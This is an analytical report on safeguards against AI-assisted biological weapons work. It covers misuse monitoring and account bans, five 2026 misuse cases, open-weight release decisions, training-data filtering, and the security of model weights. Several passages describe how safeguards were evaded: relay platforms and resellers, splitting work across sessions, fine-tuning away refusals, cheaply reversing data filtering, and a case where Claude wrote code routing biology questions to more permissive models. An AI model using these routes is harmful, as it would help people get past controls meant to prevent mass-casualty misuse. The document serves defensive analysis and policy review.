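A developer has to notice misuse before it can close an account. Each request the classifier guard blocks may be a warning about the person who sent it. But some misuse looks harmless one message at a time, so developers also monitor usage by searching for patterns across many messages and accounts. This monitoring is a barrier only if someone acts on the findings.

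### From a flag to a closed account

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* sets out how the company's investigators handle a suspicious case.

- Flag: detection tools pick out worrying activity. Leads also come from enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources.
- Review: investigators work out what the person was doing and how.
- Attribution: they identify the person or group, if the evidence allows.
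- Closure: they ban the accounts involved.
- Follow-up: they use the findings to improve the safeguards and, when relevant, share them with governments and other partners.

This chain has the three parts of an active barrier. The flag detects the problem, the reviewer decides what to do and the ban cuts off access.

Anthropic says that employees cannot by default read stored conversations with its strongest models. They must go through a controlled access process, which an automated flag can trigger. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven years, so a reviewer can connect a new flag with an old one.

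Most bans can't involve much investigation. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. That total covers every kind of violation, and the company does not say how many bans concerned biology. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. In the previous six months, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3%. The higher reversal rate could reflect more mistaken bans or a more generous appeals process.

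The last step in a serious case is to report the person to the authorities, who can find out what the person is doing in the laboratory. A ban only removes someone from one company's service. But a report does not itself stop a model from helping, so it strengthens the barrier only if it keeps the person from coming back or using another company's model.

Anthropic decides for itself when such a report is relevant. A policy proposal from Anthropic lists the "critical safety incidents" that would concern a government: theft or malicious modification of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. A ban for suspected weapons work that has not yet harmed anyone is not on the list. A duty to report every suspicion would expose many innocent scientists, but a duty to report only the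 most serious bans would be reasonable.

### Five biological cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. They used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos.

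| Case | How Anthropic noticed | How long it ran | What Anthropic did | Why intent stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Virus researchers using an unauthorised platform | The guard blocked a grant application for work at a military institute | Start not stated; access resumed within days of the ban | Banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks, told other AI companies and governments | Similar research can lead to vaccines and treatments |
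| 2. A virus researcher hiding their location | Not stated | Several weeks and thousands of messages | Banned the account | The institution was credible, and the work could help identify natural threats |
| 3. A virus researcher using a reseller | Not stated; logins led to proxies shared with banned accounts | About an hour for this user, days for the reseller's account | Banned the account | The stated aim was protective, but the findings could serve either purpose |
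| 4. A toxin researcher in a state-supported programme | Not stated | Not stated | Banned the account in May for evading regional limits | The stated aim was new medicines |
| 5. A toxin researcher in a national programme | Not stated | Not stated, though Claude helped with quarterly reports | Banned the account in May for breaking the regional policy | The aims seemed largely medical, but the researcher asked for vague descriptions |

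The first case shows the chain most fully. The guard had blocked every exchange about the grant application, but the military connection worried reviewers enough to investigate further. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Its operator sent the traffic through American infrastructure and used a service with zero data retention, so nobody stored the exchanges for later review.

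The operator regained access within days of the ban in May, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The research continued, and Claude helped edit its results. The operator also programmed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code, because the operator presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

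In the third case, one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Reselling makes monitoring harder because one account's history may mix a dozen unrelated projects, while one person's project may be spread over several resellers. An identity check on the account holder would identify only the reseller.

The guard did little to stop the fourth and fifth cases because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or toxic agents. The company banned them for being in unsupported countries, which is much easier to establish than their intent. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule.

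More investigation does not always settle intent. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive science, because their superiors had not told them the programme's overall aim. A reviewer could have correctly concluded that such a researcher meant no harm and still have allowed help to reach a weapons programme.

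Readers also can't tell from the five cases how much misuse Anthropic misses, because the company chose them as notable examples and can't describe cases it never found. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm.

Outsiders also have to take much of Anthropic's report on trust. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who complained that nobody could verify Anthropic's claims. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. That is a good reason not to publish the names, but an independent reviewer could still examine the evidence confidentially.

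### Whether the account closes in time

Monitoring counts as a preventive barrier only if the developer flags the activity, reviews it and closes the account before the person has received sustained actionable help. Closing the account later can only limit how much more help the person gets, so it belongs on the right half of the bowtie.

The second researcher had help for weeks, so the help was certainly sustained. Anthropic judged the benefit to be limited and mostly clerical, partly because the guard on its stronger models had pushed the researcher towards weaker ones. In the third case, Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application, including the experimental design, in about an hour. Anthropic could not establish that either project was a step towards a weapon, so neither is a confirmed top event. But if the work had been for a weapon, monitoring would probably have been too late in both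 cases.

The developer's chance of closing a harmful user's account in time depends heavily on how quickly the user can get the help they want. Suppose, using invented numbers, that monitoring has a 5% chance of flagging the user on any given day, and that review and closure take another three days. If the user needs six weeks to get sustained help, the developer has about an 86% chance of closing the account first (1 − 0.95^39). If an agent provides the same help in one day, the developer has no chance of closing the account in time.

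Misuse seems to take longer to notice than to stop. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but this route to the models had been open for several weeks. Anthropic's September threat report describes criminals who used one stolen AI key for about three weeks.

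A late ban may not stop the project. The same threat report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for missiles, dividing the work among sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that could run without Claude. Someone planning a biological weapon could similarly save a plan or a set of answers before losing access.

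Monitoring therefore deserves some credit as a preventive barrier against novices. It deserves much less against trained scientists or anyone with a capable AI agent, unless an automated system can suspend the session without waiting for human review.

### What happened to offline monitoring

Offline monitoring means analysing exchanges after the model has answered. Anthropic included it in the safeguards plan it published in May 2025. A live guard has to check every exchange as it happens, which limits the time and computing power it can use. An offline classifier can use more of both, so it may catch things the live guard misses. Anthropic hoped to use offline monitoring to find jailbreaks in use and measure how often new ones appeared.

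By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it had not found the results actionable enough to prioritise. It still monitored trusted customers' use, but had to rely more on bounties, outside testers and internet searches for evidence of jailbreaks among other users. These methods can reveal that a jailbreak exists, but are less likely to identify who is quietly using it.

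Anthropic has since moved back towards analysing stored data, at least for its strongest models. In March, staff finished an internal study of how better data retention could improve the safeguards, and by May Anthropic had begun what it called a major project to change its practices for certain future models. Since 9 June, it has kept exchanges with Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Automated systems review the stored data, and Anthropic can keep it longer during a safety investigation.

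The policy does not cover other Claude models, including those the scientists used in the five biological cases. Someone could avoid it by choosing an Opus model, as the third researcher did. Anthropic considers those models less dangerous, but monitoring them would still help identify people before they found a way to use a stronger one.

Some businesses, particularly in regulated industries, objected to the 30-day rule because they could not let an outside company hold their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise, due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, while Anthropic's automated systems search it for serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons. The systems send any flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Until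 the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models for internal work with zero data retention, but the live guard stays on.

This arrangement could improve the review of a rogue employee, because an employer knows more about that person's job than Anthropic does. It would help little if the employer were running the harmful project, because the warning would go to the people responsible. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the most serious biological flags also reach someone outside the customer's organisation.

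OpenAI is testing a different way to combine privacy with monitoring, called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for misuse across related interactions without retaining customers' data, and produces only a narrowly defined safety signal. The narrow signal protects confidential research, but it may give a human reviewer too little context to tell vaccine work from weapons work.

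Anthropic also aims to have a system by January 2027 that can conduct investigations with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. A version for biology could shorten the delay between a flag and a ban, though judging intent would be just as hard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that in August the company expanded offline monitoring of AI agents that its staff use. This may help on the threat line for staff and contractors, but it does not cover customers.

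### Why closing accounts matters when people can retry

A person who can retry without limit will eventually get past a guard that blocks 99% of attempts. The amount of protection it gives therefore depends on what happens after a failed attempt.

Let p be the chance that a single attempt gets past the guard, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads the developer to close the account. The person keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the account closes. Let S be the chance of eventual success. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails but the account stays open, and the person is back at the start with the same chance S. This gives:

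S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + d − pd)

The table uses p = 0.01. For ten accounts, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − S)^10, assuming that the person opens a new account after each closure and that the developer does not link the accounts. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| Chance that a failed attempt closes the account (d) | Eventual success with one account | Eventual success with up to ten accounts |
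|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If the developer never closes accounts, eventual success is certain and takes 100 attempts on average. Closing the account after one failure in ten reduces the chance of success to about 9%, but ten fresh accounts raise it to about 62%, and 25 raise it to about 91%. Ten accounts is not many for an organised group. Anthropic's threat report describes one network of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, which its operators used to copy Claude's abilities.

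A better guard does not remove the need to close accounts. If p were 0.001 instead of 0.01, someone who never lost an account would still succeed eventually, after about 1,000 attempts on average, and software can send that many. With a d of 0.1, the same improvement would cut the chance of success with one account from about 9% to about 1%.

The formula assumes that the account closes immediately after the failed attempt. Suppose instead that the person can make 50 more attempts while a reviewer considers the flag. With a p of 0.01 and a d of 0.1, the chance of success with one account rises from 9% to about 45%. A temporary suspension during the review would prevent this, but it would also interrupt innocent users.

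False alarms limit how high a developer can set d. In the earlier example, only ten of the 5,000 exchanges the classifier blocked were dangerous. If each block came from a different account and had a 10% chance of closing it, the developer would close about 499 innocent accounts for every harmful one. Human review reduces mistakes but makes closure slower. Waiting for several suspicious requests from the same person also reduces mistakes, although it gives that person more attempts.

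Real attempts also differ from the model. A person learns from failures, which raises p, while the developer may repair the weakness, which lowers it. The table overstates the danger if each useful answer needs a separate success, because one success is not yet the top event. But someone who finds a working jailbreak can often use it again, and monitoring that relies on blocked requests may detect nothing once the requests start getting through.

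Blocking, monitoring and identity checks partly form one barrier on the threat lines for plain questions, jailbreaks and harmless-looking questions. The guard's blocking determines how often an attempt succeeds and supplies many of the flags for monitoring. Monitoring determines how many attempts a person gets from each account, and identity checks limit how many accounts the person can open. If any of the three is missing, the other two protect much less against someone who keeps trying.

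These measures are only partly one barrier because each can sometimes help without the others. The guard can stop a person who tries once and gives up. An outside tip can expose an account that the guard never flagged, and an identity check can keep a banned user from returning. But the measures can also fail together. The Next Web reports that the setting that turned off Anthropic's guard on its contractor platforms also turned off logging, so reviewers received no record of the traffic.

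Multiplying separate PFDs for the guard, monitoring and identity checks would therefore overstate the protection. It would be better to measure one figure for the whole system by letting testers retry and open new accounts until they either get sustained help or can no longer get back in.

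## Models whose weights are published

Guards, identity checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they have no effect when someone downloads open weights and runs the model on a private computer.

### Which barriers disappear

| Barrier or control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier guard | Checks exchanges and can block them | Absent, unless the user chooses to install one |
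| Refusal training | Works against plain questions | Present at first, but the user can remove it |
| Identity checks and vetting | Tie access to a person or organisation | Absent: nobody needs an account |
| Monitoring | Can find patterns in stored exchanges | Absent: the developer has no logs |
| Account closure | Ends access | Absent: there is no account to close |
| Repair and recall | The developer can fix or withdraw the model | Impossible for copies that people already have |

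Refusal training is the only barrier built into the published weights, and it is easy to remove. OpenAI's researchers tried removing it from the open model gpt-oss before its release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% and left the model's abilities intact. The paper adds that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public, so a novice can download one. Coding agents lower the skill needed still further, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*.

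Without account closure, a person can also retry without limit, and will eventually get past any refusals that remain.

Publishing a model's weights permanently removes the developer's ability to recall it. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can stop offering the download but can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone in June because it controlled the only copies.

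Many people use open models through a hosting company, which can run its own guard and close accounts. Those uses belong on the threat lines for hosted models. The host's safeguards don't help on this line, because a person planning a weapon can download the model instead.

### How far open models trail closed ones

These losses matter more because open models trail closed ones by only months. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag since January at four months, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, was about eight months behind the leading American models, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

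Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably more reliable, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI reported a gap of six to seven months in October, while the AI Security Institute found a gap of four to five months on narrow tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025.

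The gap in biology also seems small. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open model, compares Beam with 12 other open models on tests from SecureBio. SecureBio had given the same kinds of test to a version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 in April.

| Test | Best open model | Beam | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
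| Molecular biology | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5% | 56.2% | 33% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% (Beam) | 61% | 64.7% | 31% |
| Rare expert knowledge | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9% | 53.2% | 14% |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in July, three months after the GPT-5.5 tests. The comparison is rough because the test versions and graders may differ, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Still, in May 2025 Anthropic stopped ruling out that its models could significantly help novices. If open models are at most ten months behind, the best of them have probably reached that level of capability, so a reviewer should assume that the hazard is present on this line as well.

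Open models, whose weights are published, have weaker documented safeguards than closed models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test with 398 biology questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public, and 144 harmless ones. Of the 52 models tested, the most cautious refused almost all the dangerous questions, but no open model refused half of them. Reflection AI got higher figures for some open models when it ran the test. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss 61.3%, but the other ten open models it tested refused 35.9% or less.

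These rates apply only to unaltered copies. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but that users who host it themselves can still get around its safeguards.

### The decision to release

The strongest barrier on this line is the developer's decision, before release, whether to publish the weights. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and can keep the weights private if it judges those abilities unacceptable. This can stop the threat completely for that model, but the decision deserves no further credit once the weights are public.

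OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss is the best-documented example. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the company's High threshold for biological threats, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues acted as a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it further on biology and web browsing. They then compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. The two were about equal on SecureBio's tests.

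On the second question, in most tests at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. An internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High, and OpenAI released the weights.

The study's main strength is that it tested the most dangerous version of the model the researchers could make. On one biology test, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version outscored human experts. A developer that tested only the ordinary version would have badly underestimated the model's capabilities.

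The study is a limited basis for a permanent decision. It tested knowledge and planning, not what people could do with the model. It also used the training methods and tools of 2025, and an attacker can apply better ones to the same weights years later. A developer should therefore leave a wide margin below its threshold, which is hard to do when the tests are only rough proxies for danger.

Other developers have also published their reasoning. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that openly releasing a Meta model was unlikely to increase the risk of a biological or chemical catastrophe. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that it makes no material difference compared with similar open models. The company ran its automated biology tests with Beam's safety training in place, so they are weaker evidence about an altered copy than OpenAI's tests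 were.

Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 people without a science background had five hours to plan a dangerous biology project, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Experts helped design the scoring. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection's trial is too small to support its conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. Two of the ten Kimi K3 users scored above zero, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 56%. No group worked without a model, so the trial could compare Beam with Kimi but could not measure the uplift from either. The participants also had less training than the novice in this bowtie. The trial does provide some evidence for the much weaker conclusion that Beam is no more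 dangerous than Kimi.

### "The information is already available"

People who defend open release often say the information is already available. They may mean that it is in published papers, or that another open model already provides it.

The first claim, even if true, doesn't show that a model adds little. In Anthropic's planning trial, the group with Claude scored far higher than the group with only the internet, although both could read the same papers. The model probably helped by finding the relevant parts, explaining them and fitting them together, which a novice can't do alone. The claim has better support in the laboratory, where the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from a model over the internet.

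The second claim is stronger. It concerns marginal risk, the extra risk from one more release given what people can already get. When Beam came out, anyone could already download Kimi K3, which scored about ten points higher than Beam on two of SecureBio's four knowledge tests and about the same on the other two, so keeping Beam private would have denied an attacker very little.

But every release changes the baseline for the next one. To use invented numbers, if each developer accepted a model that raised the risk by 5% over the best existing open model, the risk would double after 15 such releases (1.05^15 ≈ 2.1) without anyone having decided to double it. OpenAI's first question guards against this by setting a fixed limit, whatever other developers have published, whereas Reflection's "Limited" rating only compares the model with others.

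A trial could separate the two claims by giving one group the internet, a second the internet and the best existing open model, and a third the internet and the new model with its refusals removed. Comparing the first two groups would show how much existing open models help, and comparing the second and third would show how much the new model adds. A developer could then report both numbers, instead of using a small marginal risk to suggest that the total risk is small.

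### Removing hazardous material from training data

A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. Before pretraining, the first stage of training, software removes documents on hazardous subjects from the text the model will learn from. This filtering is a passive barrier on the bowtie.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that filtering pretraining data works. It compares several models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch, some of them on filtered text. The strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the others on general knowledge, but much worse on harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous ones. On one version of the biology test, they did no better than chance.

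The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this training, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Unrelated further training, which often destroys those later safeguards by accident, did not restore the knowledge either.

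However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker with suitable text could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle. The fairly harmless dataset they used cost over $200,000 to produce, including its test questions.

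Filtering therefore deserves some credit against a novice, who would struggle to collect the right material, but much less against a trained scientist, who may already have it. If one skilled person restores the knowledge and publishes the altered model, filtering deserves no more credit against the novice than against the scientist.

An attacker may not need to restore the knowledge that filtering left out. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when given one. They note that a person could search for such passages without a model. But an agent that searches, reads and combines many sources could help a novice more than a search engine does, so this weakness has become more important as agents have improved.

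Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested data filtering on protein language models, a type of biological design tool that learns from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Filtering therefore removed more of the unwanted ability from larger models and almost none of their ability with other proteins.

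Restoring the lost performance again cost little, at most about $80 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it may be higher for the much larger language models that people now download. The protection was also uneven, since a single family of viruses accounted for over three-quarters of one of the measured drops in performance.

Removing only some of the biology text from a model's training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction, and found no substantial difference in biology performance.

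A related case comes from cybersecurity. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so filtering reduced the ability by much less than general progress had raised it. Filtering may work better in biology, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill that no developer would remove, while virology depends more on specific facts.

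Filtering for biology is far from universal, even among developers that publish their methods. Reflection AI filtered Beam's pretraining data for personal information and sexual content, and says it will add filters for particular harms in future models.

### Training meant to resist modification

Some researchers try to make the weights hard to alter. One approach, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when it processes text about a hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary further training on unrelated text quickly undid this. Unlike filtering, however, circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information included in their input.

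Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of attack than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Teaching the filtered models false biology was meant to make them worse at the test questions, but it often made them better.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a newer method that works during pretraining. It alternates normal training on filtered text with steps that push the model away from the unwanted subject. In a model of 1 billion parameters, an attacker would need over 20 times as much further training to restore the knowledge as they would after filtering alone.

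If filtering alone costs an attacker $100 to reverse, a 20-fold increase raises that to $2,000, which many individuals could afford. The need for more training text might be a bigger obstacle than the money. Glarou and Jaggi used general medical text as the unwanted subject, and their model was hundreds of times smaller than Beam, so the factor of 20 may not carry over to biological weapons knowledge in a current model. Until someone shows that it does, this kind of training deserves little credit against anyone with technical skill.

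### The cases for and against open release

Open weights help safety research. O'Brien and colleagues could compare filtered and unfiltered models only because they controlled the weights, and they published their models so that others could continue the work. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open model directly, whereas most of the evidence about Anthropic's safeguards comes from Anthropic.

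Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) makes a competitive argument for open release, calling it essential to American leadership in technology and to national security. Customers have more practical reasons to choose open models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a general text comparison and cost 40% less, and that companies and governments would be able to run it on their own systems. An open model may also be the only capable one a small laboratory can use for virology if it can't pass a closed developer's vetting.

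Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many of them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals. His objection is even stronger in biology, because a software company can release a fix within days, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

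The main argument for restricting publication is that it can't be undone. A company that waits six months and finds that its model was harmless has lost some customers and delayed some research, but if it publishes a model and then finds that it helps novices make weapons, it can do almost nothing about it. Governments have paid less attention to open models than to closed ones. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models does not appear to cover open models so far.

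One company's restriction achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model the next month, so restriction works best when the leading open developers agree on a limit. It also doesn't have to apply to the whole model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of openness, with each decision based on demonstrated safety and the risks in each case. For biology, a developer could publish a version trained without hazardous material and keep a complete version on its own servers for vetted scientists. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that might produce both versions from one training run, by confining the dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete before publication. The split would mostly affect virologists who can't get vetted access, while programmers and most businesses would lose very little.

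## Stolen weights and copied capabilities

A developer that never publishes its weights can still have them stolen. The thief can then run the model without the guard, the identity checks or the monitoring, as with a downloaded open model. Theft is therefore a common-cause failure for a hosted model, because a single security lapse bypasses every barrier on the developer's servers.

Theft is worse than publication in one respect, because a thief gets a leading model, while open models trail the best closed ones by months. Offering the strongest version only to vetted users doesn't protect against theft, because Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, and anyone who stole the public version would also have the restricted one. Anthropic has left some material out of its models' training data to make them less dangerous, but thinks a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this by fine-tuning.

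The American research organisation RAND judged in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would have little trouble misusing a stolen model. The thief needs computers to run it and a description of its structure, which the weights may reveal. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

### Keeping a stolen model or spreading it

Theft splits into two threat lines with different barriers. If a thief keeps the model for private use, the security around the weights is the only barrier. If the thief passes it on, novices who could never have stolen it can use it too, but there is a second barrier. The thief has to let people know the model is available, so the developer may find out and have it shut down.

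A takedown is a preventive barrier only if it comes before anyone has received sustained actionable help. It might come in time if the thief runs the model on a single website, but this is much less likely once people have downloaded the weights. A reviewer could give takedowns some credit in the first case and almost none in the second.

The two lines probably involve different thieves. A state has good reasons to keep a stolen model secret, since sharing it would reveal the theft and help rivals. A criminal who wants money or an activist who wants attention has more reason to sell or publish it. But a state's copy could also leak, as other models have. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

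### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it. From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for multiple independent layers of security, so that a single unknown weakness does not expose the weights.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Independent layers | Credit for Anthropic's published claim |
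|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Not set | Credit |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Not set | Credit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Two | Some against outsiders, none against insiders who can reach the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Four | None |
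| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight | None |

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, who largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offers its lists as guidance, so completing every item for SL4 does not show that a company can stop a state.

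RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements. Its publication is not evidence that any company has met them.

### Where Anthropic's protection falls

Anthropic aims to protect the weights of its stronger models against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. That aim does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. The main exclusions were the same in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that month's report by the security blog ai.rud.is.

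"Sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defines these insiders by their access. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so it could include an engineer with no special skill at theft. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminals, so Anthropic's claim covers the outsiders at that level but not the insiders who matter most.

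Anthropic lists ten notable security controls, including approval by a second employee for access to weights, a ban on unapproved software and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Under the rules of the bowtie, these don't count as ten barriers, because some of them, such as the speed limit, can't stop a theft alone. But at one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days (both figures are invented). That gives staff time to detect the theft through monitoring and cut the connection, so the limit, the monitoring and the response together form one barrier.

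An outsider can't tell how many independent barriers the ten controls provide. In February, Anthropic withheld some detail about one of them. In August, according to ai.rud.is, it withheld caveats about six without saying which.

Anthropic also says that no frontier developer can currently stop the attackers Anthropic excludes. That may well be true, but Anthropic is judging competitors whose systems it does not run. A reviewer should place OpenAI and Google DeepMind on RAND's scale using their own claims and tests.

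Independent checks would help. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

### How much credit security deserves

A single PFD for weight security would be misleading because the barrier stops some attackers far more often than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 20 serious attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that a state makes one attempt every five years with a 50% chance. The expected number of thefts is 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12 a year. Cutting the criminals' chance of success to a tenth reduces this only to 0.102, while halving the state's chance reduces it to 0.07.

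Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes other routes to its models, for example by verifying customers more strictly. Better barriers on the lines for hosted models may therefore lead to more attempts to steal weights. Anthropic also expects its systems to become harder to defend as it adds computing from providers whose security varies, so a reviewer shouldn't carry last year's credit forward without new evidence.

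States matter less for this bowtie than the arithmetic suggests, because a state that steals a model and keeps it private mostly falls outside the bowtie's scope. But the gap in protection is becoming more serious. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who are also the most likely to get past the company's security.

In its February recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks only for precautions against opportunistic theft when a model can help with known weapons, but for security roughly in line with SL4 when a model can help with novel ones. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. RAND warns that some of the measures for higher security levels may take years to put in place, so a developer that waits for a model to cross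 that threshold will probably have started too late.

The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that weight security deserves more credit, because national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The contractors who misused an API key in April had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and The Next Web reports that nobody took any weights. But they had gained use of the model, so the episode is little evidence of how well the weights are protected against someone trying to steal them.

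A much better test would be for an outside team with experience of state attackers to try to steal the weights. The developer could publish how far the team got and how quickly staff noticed, without revealing the team's methods. The test would have to cover every copy of the weights because, as RAND points out, one less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive protection.

The developer should also report how many people can access the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They agreed much more on the value of confidential computing, in which hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. The technology was not ready for production in mid-2024, so a developer that claims credit for it now would need to show that it works at full scale.

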